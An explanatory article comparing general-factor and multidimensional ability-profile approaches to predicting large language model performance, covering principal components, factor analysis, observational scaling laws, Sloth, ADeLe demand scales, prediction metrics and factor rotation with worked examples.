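# General capability factor versus multidimensional capability profiles in predicting AI performance

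## What capability factors, ability profiles and predictions are

Developers run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on dozens of standard tests, called benchmarks, and publish the scores, mostly as percentages. People who read these scores usually want to know how a model will do on something the tests did not cover. A hospital wants to know whether a model will summarise its discharge notes correctly, and a regulator wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous that nobody has yet tried with it. Both have to predict this from past scores. The law sometimes requires such a judgement. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), puts a general-purpose model in a "systemic risk" class if it has "high impact capabilities", and lists benchmarks among the tools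 for deciding whether it does.

Researchers have proposed two main ways to predict a model's performance from a table of scores. One compresses the model's scores into one, two or three numbers. The other gives the model a level on each of many scales and compares those levels with what a new task requires.

### Scores, components and factors

An item is one question or problem, which a grader marks right, wrong or partly right. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, and a model's score on it is usually the percentage of items it gets right. A score matrix is a table with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. The matrix below is an invented example.

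| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The columns mostly rise together, with D best at everything and A worst, so a single number can summarise much of the difference between the models. The first principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, after subtracting each column's average, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For this table the weights are about 0.71 for maths, 0.65 for coding and 0.28 for reading, and the four models score −42, −15, +15 and +42 on the component. A second component would capture as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

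Variance explained is the share of the differences between models that a component reproduces. In the invented table, a single component, which gives each model one number, reproduces about 94%. Most of the missing 6% is in the reading column. Reading scores estimated from the component are about 61 for B and 69 for C, but the true scores are 70 and 60. Someone who relied on these estimates to choose between B and C for a reading task would pick the wrong model.

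The percentage also depends on whether the analyst first rescales the scores. Rescaling every column to the same spread, as Zhu (2026) does for frontier models in *One Capability or Many?*, lowers the percentage for this table from 94% to about 88%. Reading scores vary least, so they counted for little in the raw version, and rescaling gives them equal weight.

A component is arithmetic on scores and makes no claim about where the scores came from. A latent factor does make such a claim. It is an unobserved quantity that supposedly produces the scores, and the usual model for it is

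x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, f is its level on each factor, L holds the loadings (how strongly each factor moves each benchmark) and e is error. In words, C's maths score is C's hidden level multiplied by the maths loading, plus whatever is peculiar to that maths test. The error term is the important difference. As Kearns points out, principal component analysis has no such term, so a faulty answer key or a leaked test set ends up inside the components along with real skill. Zhu prefers factors for the same reason: a component mixes the variance that benchmarks share with the variance unique to each one, while a factor model tries to isolate the shared part.

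A general capability factor is a single latent quantity on which all or nearly all benchmarks load positively. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this.

Any influence common to all the benchmarks will produce such a factor, so finding one in benchmark scores does not show that models have a single underlying ability. If A, B, C and D were models of the same design in four sizes, size would explain the scores in the table about as well as general ability would. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier analyses of language models largely reflects model size.

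### Performance and ability

Components and factors are both derived from benchmark scores. A benchmark score measures performance, which depends on both the model and the test, so the same model scores lower on a harder test. Ability is meant to be a property of the model alone and to stay the same when the mix of test items changes.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates each test item from 0 to 5+ on its demand level, meaning how much of a given ability or kind of knowledge it requires. The paper defines a model's ability as the demand level at which the model has a 50% chance of success, provided the item's other demands are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, gets 62% of about 3,800 items right in a set where natural-science knowledge is the leading demand, and its estimated ability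 on that scale is 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 items to the test would lower its average accuracy to below 40%. Its ability estimate would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

The example shows what the definition achieves, but its result follows from the calculation itself. Copies of old items cannot change the success rate at any level. New level-5 items from another source could still shift the estimate if they were hard for a reason the rating missed, so testing on new items is needed to find out whether measured abilities hold steady from one test to the next.

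An ability profile lists a system's ability level on each demand scale. Radar charts of benchmark results look similar, but they normally plot percentages, and 70% on one set of logic items doesn't necessarily mean more ability than 50% on a harder set.

### Three things to predict

"Predicting performance" can mean at least three different jobs, and much of the disagreement over how to describe models comes from running them together.

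Predicting AI performance can mean three different tasks. The first is to predict a model's average score on a new benchmark. For example, a buyer comparing products may want to use Model C's scores in maths, coding and reading to predict its overall score on a law exam. The second is to predict success on a single new item, such as whether Model C will answer a particular question correctly. A firm can use this prediction to decide, request by request, whether to use the model or pass the work to a person. The third is to predict the score of a model that nobody has tested yet. Model E, for example, is still in training, and its developer knows its design and computing budget but has no results for it.

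Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fit a curve that links a few components of ordinary benchmark scores to the score on some harder benchmark. They can then forecast a stronger model's score on the harder benchmark, provided some weaker models have already been tested on it. In the supplement to their paper, Zhou and colleagues contrast this method with their own assessors, which are separate predictors that estimate whether a given model will succeed on a given item. An assessor can handle an item that no model has seen, but each of theirs is trained on one model's past results, so that model must already have been tested on a large set of items.

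A representation of capability can be good at one of these jobs and useless at another. C's coding score of 70% is a sensible forecast of its average on a second coding benchmark of similar difficulty, but it is worthless for forecasting single items because it gives the easiest and the hardest the same 70% chance. Zhou and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, averages 79.8% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, but that this average does not show which problems it will get wrong. Conversely, a predictor might rank every item correctly from easiest to hardest but set each probability 20 points too high, which would make its forecast of the average 20 points too high as well.

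### Scoring a prediction

A fair test of a predictor needs held-out data, meaning results not used to build it. With 1,000 items, an analyst might fit the predictor on 900 and test it on the other 100. Held-out predictive validity is how well a representation of capability predicts those held-out results. If the same data is used for fitting and testing, a flexible enough method can score well just by reproducing that data.

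The separation is easy to break by accident. Suppose an analyst extracts factors from the whole invented table and then uses them to "predict" the reading column. The reading scores helped shape those factors, so the prediction already uses the scores it is meant to predict. Zhu avoids this by leaving out the target benchmark and re-estimating the factors in each round of testing, using only the models set aside for fitting.

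The difficulty of the check depends on which data the analyst holds out. If the analyst holds out a random tenth of the items, most of them will closely resemble items used for fitting. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test, as the term is used here, holds out whole tasks or whole benchmarks. For example, an analyst might fit on 19 benchmarks and predict results on every item of the twentieth. Zhou and colleagues report separate results for held-out items, tasks and benchmarks, which shows how quickly their predictors lose accuracy as the test material becomes less similar to the fitting data.

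For single items a predictor outputs a probability of success, and three measures of its quality are common.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the predictions were 0.9 and 0.6 for two items a model solved, and 0.7 and 0.2 for two it failed, the success has the higher prediction in three of the four success–failure pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

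Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual success rates. The analyst sorts predictions into bins, compares the average prediction in each bin with the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose one bin has 100 items with a prediction of 0.8, and the model solves 70 of them. The gap for that bin is 0.10. If a second bin has 100 items with a prediction of 0.3 and the model solves 30, its gap is zero, and the ECE over both bins is 0.05.

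The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. For the four items in the AUROC example, the score is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.175. Better ranking and better calibration can both lower the score, so the score alone cannot show which of the two a predictor lacks.

One measure is not enough to judge predictions, as C's 70% coding score shows. Predicting a 70% chance of success on every item in that coding benchmark gives a perfect ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21, which looks respectable, but an AUROC of 0.5. Zhou and colleagues likewise describe average accuracy as unable to separate successes from failures, and as well calibrated only on the kind of test that produced it.

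For forecasts of a whole benchmark score, analysts report the error in points or its square, which suits these forecasts better than any of the three measures above. Zhu, for instance, compares mean squared errors on rescaled scores. An AUROC of 0.75 can't be compared directly with an error of three percentage points, because they have no common unit. So if one study favours a few factors and another favours a long profile, both may be right about what they measured, and it may still be unclear which description is better.

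### The two positions

The low-dimensional position is that one to three numbers capture most of the differences between models, and that forecasting should start with them. It appeals partly for practical reasons, since averaging many flawed benchmarks should give a steadier estimate than any one of them, and a model with only a few results can still get a score. Ruan and colleagues are the position's best-known proponents in forecasting. In their score matrix, one component explains nearly 80% of the variance and three explain about 97%. Others use a single dimension. Zhu cites 2025 work by Ho and colleagues that links 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. A more recent factor analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), covers 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds that one factor explains 75% of the total variance. The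 paper interprets this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that current benchmarks keep measuring the same thing.

The multidimensional position holds that a useful description must specify what a model can and cannot do, in terms that also apply to tasks nobody has tried. Its main proponents are Zhou and colleagues, including José Hernández-Orallo, who has long advocated measuring AI systems by their abilities. Their method, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), rates items on 18 demand scales. The 2025 preprint of their paper illustrates the appeal with a toy case in which a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method predicts failure because the item needs 4 on the second ability and the model has 2. Averaging would hide this shortfall, since the model's average level is 2.25 and the item's average demand is only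 1.25.

They also object to factors and components as such, calling them "populational" because the numbers depend on which models and benchmarks were analyzed and can change whenever new models are added. An ADeLe profile uses only one model's results, but it also depends on the 18 scales people chose, the rating instructions they wrote, and how GPT-4o, another language model, applied them to the items.

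The two positions are more compatible than their advocates sometimes suggest. Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two rise together in existing models. If each current model's logic level equalled its chemistry level, a single number would fully describe each model on both abilities. But an item that needed hard logic and no chemistry would still differ from one that needed both, and taking that difference into account might improve predictions for single items. The two sides disagree about how much the further dimensions add to predictions on held-out data, and for which of the three jobs.

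## Forecasting from a few components: observational scaling laws

Scaling laws forecast a model's performance from the amount of computation, or compute, its developer uses to train it. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. It is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Within one family of models, such as Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, error falls along a regular curve as compute grows. A developer can fit that curve to small models and extend it to predict the error of a larger one.

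Each model family has its own curve. A developer with better training text gets more out of the same compute, so one line can't fit two families, and most families come in only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable fit. Ruan and colleagues proposed a way to pool the families. They assumed that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few underlying capabilities, and that performance on harder tasks depends on those capabilities in the same way for every family. If that holds, a forecaster can ignore compute, calculate a model's capabilities from its ordinary benchmark scores, and fit a single curve to all the families. They call this an observational scaling law because it uses existing models and requires no new training.

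### Eight benchmarks, three components

The score matrix covers 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They range from Pythia models with 70 million parameters to Falcon with 180 billion, and several families, such as CodeLlama and StarCoder, were trained heavily on code. The eight benchmarks are MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande (commonsense reasoning), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), HumanEval (programming), TruthfulQA (truthfulness) and XWinograd (pronoun puzzles in several languages). Less than 1% of the scores were missing, and Ruan and colleagues filled those gaps with estimates from the first component. They subtracted each benchmark's average from its scores but did not rescale them.

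The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance. It is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, and they interpret it as general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and they call it reasoning. The third mainly reflects programming. The second and third add a combined 17 percentage points or so. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave a similar pattern, with three components explaining about 98.6% of the variance.

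A programming component is not surprising in a collection with so many code specialists. CodeLlama-7B scores 34% on HumanEval and 61% on HellaSwag, while the much larger Llama-2-70B scores 30% and 87%. No single number can reproduce such a reversal in ranking. Without the code models, the third component might look quite different, and Ruan and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

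The components' names are interpretations too. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis with non-negative matrix factorisation, which forbids negative weights. This produced different components, some of them correlated with each other. The researchers interpreted one as reasoning and another as language understanding. Both methods compress the scores well, so an analyst can't use compression to decide which set of names is right.

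The first component separates models over a wider range of scale than any single benchmark, rising smoothly with training compute across at least five orders of magnitude. HellaSwag barely separates large models, which all score near the top, and MMLU barely separates small models, which all score near chance.

### The three equations

The method rests on three relationships. One links benchmark scores to capabilities. For a model with capabilities S₁, S₂ and S₃, its score B on a benchmark is approximately

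B ≈ γ₁S₁ + γ₂S₂ + γ₃S₃

Each benchmark has its own weights γ, which are the same for every model. Because S₁, S₂ and S₃ are principal components, an analyst can calculate each capability as a weighted sum of published scores. The method therefore works for models such as GPT-4, whose developers don't disclose their training compute.

Another relationship links capability to compute, C, within a single family:

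S ≈ θ log C + ν

Each model family has its own θ and ν, and θ measures how much capability the family gains as compute increases. For the first component, this straight line fits well in every family examined, with an R² (the share of variation that the line reproduces) above 0.9. The slopes differ across families, with the component rising by 0.52 for every tenfold increase in compute among Llama-2 models but by only 0.13 among the older OPT models. The fits are weaker for the second and third components. A high R² is easier to get with few points, and Llama-2 has only three.

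The forecast itself comes from the relationship between capability and accuracy, Y, on a harder task:

logit(Y) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The logit of an accuracy Y is log(Y / (1 − Y)). It equals 0 at 50%, about 2 at 88% and about −2 at 12%. Equal steps in capability therefore change accuracy very little near 0% or 100% and much more in between, which gives an S-shaped curve. (The paper states the equation for error rates but fits it to accuracy. It also allows a slightly raised floor, which most of the fits did not need.) Each task has its own coefficients β and α, but nothing in the equation depends on the model's family. This assumption allows one curve to be used for all 21 families.

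Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas, so the arithmetic is easy to follow for a particular case. One formula forecasts accuracy on GSM8K when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. They left GSM8K itself out of the inputs. Expressed in benchmark scores from 0 to 1, with the components multiplied out, it is

logit(Y) = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

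They fitted the formula to models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-70B used ten times as much, and its seven scores, in the same order, are 0.698, 0.673, 0.873, 0.837, 0.449, 0.825 and 0.299. For these scores, the formula gives a logit of about 0.42, or an accuracy of 60%. Their companion formula for answering directly, without written reasoning, gives 17%. The two formulas therefore predict that written reasoning raises Llama-2-70B's accuracy by about 43 percentage points.

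To make results easier to read, the paper expresses a model's capability as the training compute that a model from a reference family, Llama-2, would need to match it on the task. For Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, the formula above gives 51%, which corresponds to a Llama-2 model trained with about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. Training Qwen1.5-7B took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, so a Llama-2 model would need roughly three times as much compute to match it on this task.

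### Forecasting "emergent" abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models score near chance on a task and larger ones suddenly do well. If such jumps were truly abrupt, researchers could not predict them from the results of weak models. Ruan and colleagues argue that many of the jumps are steep S-curves that earlier studies sampled at too few points. On their fitted curve for three-digit subtraction, accuracy rises from about 3% at a Llama-2-equivalent compute of 10²² FLOPs to 89% at 10²³, so the improvement would look abrupt to someone who had tested only one model on each side of the rise.

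They tested four tasks that earlier work had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The default cutoff was the compute of Llama-2-7B, 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs. They fitted on the 47 models at or below it and tested on the 30 above it. They also calculated the components and filled in missing scores using only the 47 weaker models. For the arithmetic tasks, this cutoff made prediction trivial because many of the weaker models were already close to perfect, so they cut it to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the inputs.

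The baseline was a curve that predicts accuracy from training compute alone. The table gives the mean squared errors from the paper's original release, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1, and their square roots in percentage points.

| Task | Training compute | Three components |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 0.013 (11 points) | 0.0026 (5 points) |
| Persian questions | 0.0095 (10 points) | 0.0023 (5 points) |
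| Three-digit subtraction | 0.075 (27 points) | 0.017 (13 points) |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0.11 (33 points) | 0.012 (11 points) |

The components did better on every task, though an error of 11 to 13 points on arithmetic is still large. When the cutoff was moved so that the test set held anywhere from 60% to 5% of the models, three components still had much lower total error than training compute or model size in seven of eight set-ups.

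However, training compute is a weak baseline. The component forecast for a strong model uses that model's own scores on up to eight benchmarks, while the compute forecast uses only the model's training compute, so the component forecast ought to be more accurate. The comparison among different numbers of components, described below, is more informative about dimensionality.

The approach had difficulty with some other tasks. On one that asks models to transliterate text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the forecast did not match the actual trend, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks may not cover the abilities involved. On Persian questions, few of the weaker models scored above chance, so the 95% confidence interval around the forecast was wider.

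### Forecasting agents and the value of prompting techniques

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by issuing commands and reading the results. Ruan and colleagues used models' scores on ordinary benchmarks to forecast their overall scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the best-scoring 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. According to the paper, the models used for fitting were weaker than GPT-3.5, and the held-out models scored more than ten points higher than them.

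The mean squared error was about 0.0002 on AgentBench and 0.0036 on AgentBoard, which correspond to typical errors of roughly 1.5 and 6 points. The forecasts could not be compared with a compute baseline because the developers of the commercial models had not published their compute figures. These are the paper's most striking forecasts, but they were also tested on the fewest models, two on one benchmark and one on the other. When the authors held out a larger share of the AgentBench models (20%), the forecasts followed the general trend but were somewhat too low.

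The formulas for the two benchmarks also weight their inputs differently. HumanEval has a large weight in both. MMLU's weight is almost as large for AgentBench but slightly negative for AgentBoard, where GSM8K has a large weight instead. Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming matters most for agents. They may be right, but weights from correlated benchmarks are weak evidence for this, because a formula can forecast well even when its weights are a poor guide to what a task requires. In the subtraction formula, for example, the largest weight by far, 34.27, is on XWinograd, which tests pronoun resolution in several languages. That skill is very unlikely to be what makes a model good at subtraction. More likely, XWinograd scores reflect some other difference among the small models in that fit.

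The remaining test covered two prompting techniques, since developers want to know whether a technique that helps small models will still help large ones. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Self-consistency samples several such answers, here five, and takes the most common. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for GSM8K with and without each technique, using the default cutoff and leaving GSM8K out of the inputs. For each tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute, the logit of accuracy rises by 1.09 with direct answers, 2.04 with chain-of-thought and 2.19 when self-consistency is added. Chain-of-thought therefore helps much more as models improve, while self-consistency adds comparatively little. On the stronger models, the component forecasts were more accurate than those from training compute or model size.

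They repeated the chain-of-thought test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, using the average score over all the tasks. Training compute alone forecast this average reasonably well, possibly because averaging smoothed out the noise. The components still helped forecast the performance of Microsoft's Phi models, which are small, were trained partly on synthetic text, and perform far better than their compute would suggest.

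A forecaster studying a new prompting technique doesn't need to run all 47 weaker models. Ruan and colleagues selected model families whose components together give the lowest expected prediction error, and 12 models chosen this way captured the same trends as the full set. Randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with 16 models.

### Whether the second and third components help

Using more than one component improved these forecasts. Ruan and colleagues compared fits with one, two, three and four components on all their tasks. Three components gave the best forecasts on the emergent tasks and the most consistent ones on the prompting tasks, while two or three did best on the agent benchmarks. A fourth component brought no general improvement.

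This affects how to read the variance figures, because a new task may depend on the part that the general component leaves out. In the word-unscrambling formula, the "reasoning" component has a negative coefficient, about half the size of the general component's. If two models have the same general level, the formula predicts a better result for the one that is relatively weaker at mathematics and code, while a forecast from the general component alone would be the same for both.

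The authors chose three components partly because three gave the best results in most of their experiments, and those experiments include the held-out models on which they report success. This biases the reported results in the method's favor, though probably only slightly, because there were only four options to choose from. A cleaner test would fix the number of components and the formulas first, then predict the performance of models released later.

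### The preregistered forecasts

Ruan and colleagues ran that test. They published their formulas with the first release of the paper in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models without refitting. By 1 September 2024 they had collected 20 new base models from eight families, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-V2.

The forecasts held up reasonably well. On GSM8K they followed the general trend and were more accurate than forecasts from training compute, although the authors concede that the forecasts for direct answers were "a bit off". The old curves for the emergent tasks also extended to the new models, including Llama-3.1-405B, which was far larger than any model in the original fit.

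In the same update, they tried the method on harder benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard, the components again gave reasonable forecasts, better than those based on compute. The test required new formulas, so it was not preregistered. They also chose benchmarks to suit the method, dropping two because no suitable model scored meaningfully above chance and a third, MMLU-Pro, because existing benchmarks predicted it too easily.

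The formulas held for four months and one generation of open models. The check ended before long written reasoning became part of training, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 and similar models. In 2024, users added chain-of-thought to a base model, and the formulas have separate curves for a model with and without it. A model that always reasons at length before answering doesn't clearly belong on either curve.

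### What kind of forecast this is

These forecasts require the stronger model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already have been trained and tested, though the name "scaling law" can suggest otherwise. A July 2024 revision of the paper clarified this point. The forecast of GPT-4's agent score uses GPT-4's results on MMLU, HumanEval and other standard benchmarks, along with weaker models' results on both those benchmarks and the agent tasks.

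Laboratories can therefore use the method to avoid expensive tests. A laboratory with cheap benchmark results for a new model, and agent results for a couple of dozen older ones, can estimate how well the new model will perform as an agent before testing it as one. But the method needs earlier models' results on the target task, and those results don't help if every model so far has scored at chance. This is a serious limitation for dangerous capabilities, where it matters most to predict the first model that succeeds.

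The 60% forecast for Llama-2-70B on GSM8K is an average, so it doesn't show which problems the model will solve. The paper validates its forecasts only against overall scores and doesn't test whether two or three components would be enough to predict which problems a model gets wrong.

### Forecasting models that nobody has trained

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) argues that the method is less useful in practice because it requires a trained model, while developers mainly want a forecast before they pay for training. Its alternative, skills scaling laws, predicts a large model's benchmark scores from its planned size and amount of training text, and from the results of one smaller model in the same family.

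Like the observational laws, it assumes a few latent skills. Each skill θ depends on the number of parameters, s, and the number of training tokens, t:

θ = a + b₁ log s + b₂ log t + b₃ (log s)(log t)

Families share the same b coefficients and differ only in the starting level a, so a single small model is enough to estimate a for a new family. The product term lets the benefit of extra text depend on the model's size, which a formula based on total compute doesn't allow. Each benchmark score is then an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills, with a floor to account for correct guesses.

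Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. For each family in turn, they fitted Sloth to the other families plus that family's smallest model, then predicted the scores of its larger ones. One baseline used compute alone. The other adapted the observational method by forecasting the principal components from compute and converting them back into scores. Sloth was often more accurate than both, although the method adapted for the second baseline was not designed for this use.

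Another baseline used size and tokens in the same way as Sloth but modeled each benchmark separately, with no shared skills. Sloth's errors in forecasting a larger model's average scores were similar or lower. Reducing the benchmarks to a few skills therefore did not hurt accuracy and sometimes improved it, presumably because each skill could be estimated using data from several benchmarks.

Three skills gave the best predictions on the combined data. Maia Polo and colleagues named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. These differ from the three components Ruan's group found in an overlapping set of models, largely because the benchmarks changed. The newer set includes IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and omits HumanEval from the core list. The interpretation also depends on how many skills the analyst chooses to fit. With two, instruction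 following is no longer separate from the other skills, and with four, the Maia Polo group's interpretation no longer holds.

*Sloth* comes closer than the earlier paper to predicting results on individual items. For each problem in the MATH benchmark, Maia Polo and colleagues used seven smaller models to fit a curve relating a model's skills to its probability of solving the problem. They then estimated the skills of three larger models and used the curves to predict each model's probability p of solving each problem. A model that tries a problem k times has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once, and averaging this chance over all the problems gave accurate forecasts of how performance rises with repeated attempts. But they checked only the average, where errors on individual problems could have cancelled out, and the approach works only for problems that other models have already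 attempted.

Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the method still usually needs at least one tested model from the family. The most accurate version also replaces the fixed S-curve with a small neural network, which is not guaranteed to work for models very different from those in the data.

### Uncertainty, and challenges to the curve itself

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), a group that overlaps with the earlier researchers, gave the approach a firmer statistical basis in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They used 285 models from 170 families, counting the base and tuned versions of a model as separate families. Their main addition is a prediction interval. They treat each family's efficiency as a random quantity, draw many plausible values for it and the other parameters, and report the resulting range of scores. A predicted range of 40% to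 75% may call for a different safety decision than a confident 60%.

They chose the number of skills with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The criterion improved sharply from one skill to three and levelled off after four, so they settled on four. It measures fit to the existing scores, not accuracy on new ones. To give the skills clear meanings, they tied each one to a benchmark in advance: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, HellaSwag for common sense and BIG-Bench Hard for logical and linguistic reasoning. The skills are still far from independent. The family-level ability for BIG-Bench Hard has a correlation above 0.5 with those for both MATH and HellaSwag, which is compatible with a strong general factor.

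Cai and colleagues also criticise the earlier work for giving every pairing of family and benchmark its own coefficient, which they say leads to a poor fit and weak predictions. This criticism fits ordinary compute scaling laws better than observational ones. Ruan and colleagues give the same weakness as their reason for moving to shared capabilities, and their forecasting equation has no family coefficients. The criticism does apply when forecasters use their framework to predict an untrained model's performance, because they must then estimate how efficiently the model's family converts compute into capability.

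*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the S-curve. It argues that no simple formula can describe how all tasks respond to scale, since performance improves steadily on some, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. It proposes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far in training and detailed records of how well it predicts individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic scaling law. The logistic law used the model's average prediction error on text rather than benchmark components, so the result doesn't show that the network would beat an observational law. But it does give a reason to doubt any method that assumes accuracy on every task rises along the same kind of curve.

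The relationship between compute and performance can also shift over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate what the better models, rather than typical ones, achieve at each level of training compute. They use about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to fit an S-shaped upper boundary for each task. According to a conference summary of the paper, these boundaries have stayed stable for most tasks, but the one for mathematical reasoning keeps rising as training methods improve. A compute-based forecast fitted to older models would therefore underestimate how well newer models can do at mathematics.

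An observational law is partly protected against this, because better training also raises a model's benchmark scores, and the forecast rises with them. The protection fails if new training methods raise mathematics scores much more than the other benchmark scores and the target task depends on something other than mathematics. The components would then weight the scores in proportions that suited earlier models, and the formula could overestimate or underestimate the new models' performance, depending on the task.

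## Factor analyses of benchmark scores and why their answers vary

Ruan and colleagues kept three components because three gave the best forecasts. Other researchers have analysed score matrices mainly to learn how many abilities underlie the scores, and their answers range from one to eight. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and benchmarks they chose and how they analysed the scores.

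In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made what they believed was the first analysis of this kind. They studied 29 models released between May 2020 and January 2023, using scores from HELM, a large public collection of test results. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Both studies are now dated because their models predate the training for long written reasoning that arrived in late 2024.

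Among the newer studies, *IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) ran its own tests of 60 models on 44 tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation computes from 39 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to the leading models of December 2025.

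| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Number of factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | Factor analysis, correlated factors | 3 | 82% by all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, nine of them from MMLU | Factor analysis with a general factor | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% by the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis, uncorrelated factors | 8 | 85% threshold for all eight |
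| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those in its index created since 2023 | Principal components | 1 clear, 1 borderline | About half by the first |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard | Factor analysis | 5 | 72% of shared variance by the largest |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 of the 39 | 5 of 14 | Principal components | 1 | 90% by the first |

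The percentages in the last column measure different quantities. Burnell's 82% is the total for three factors, while Krakauer's 90% is for one component. Kearns reports a percentage of only the variance that the benchmarks share, which makes the figure larger because it excludes variance specific to each benchmark. Maimon's group used 85% as one of its rules for deciding when to stop adding factors, so that figure is more a chosen threshold than a result.

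### Rotation

After extracting factors, analysts usually rotate them, which means replacing them with mixtures of the same factors chosen so that each benchmark loads heavily on as few as possible. Rotation makes factors easier to name, and it can also turn one dominant factor into several of equal size. This invented example shows the loadings of two mathematics and two reading benchmarks before and after rotation.

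| Benchmark | First factor | Second factor | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Maths B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Reading A | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Reading B | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Variance explained | 64% | 16% | 40% | 40% |

Before rotation, the table seems to show a strong general ability with a minor contrast between mathematics and reading, but after rotation it seems to show two separate, equally important abilities. Both versions explain 80% of the variance in total and reproduce every correlation equally well, so the data give no basis for choosing between them.

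After rotation, Burnell and colleagues' three factors explain 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. They interpret the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning, and conclude that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". But their 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56. For K benchmarks with an average correlation of r, the first principal component of the rescaled scores must explain at least (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance, which is 58% here. An analyst who stopped at the first component could therefore have reported a general factor from the same data. The rotated factors are also correlated, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling.

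The results also depend on how the scores are scaled. Kearns first analysed raw percentages and found that one factor explained 72% of the shared variance and another 16%. He then applied a logit transformation, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale, and corrected for guessing. The three largest factors now explained 41%, 37% and 14%.

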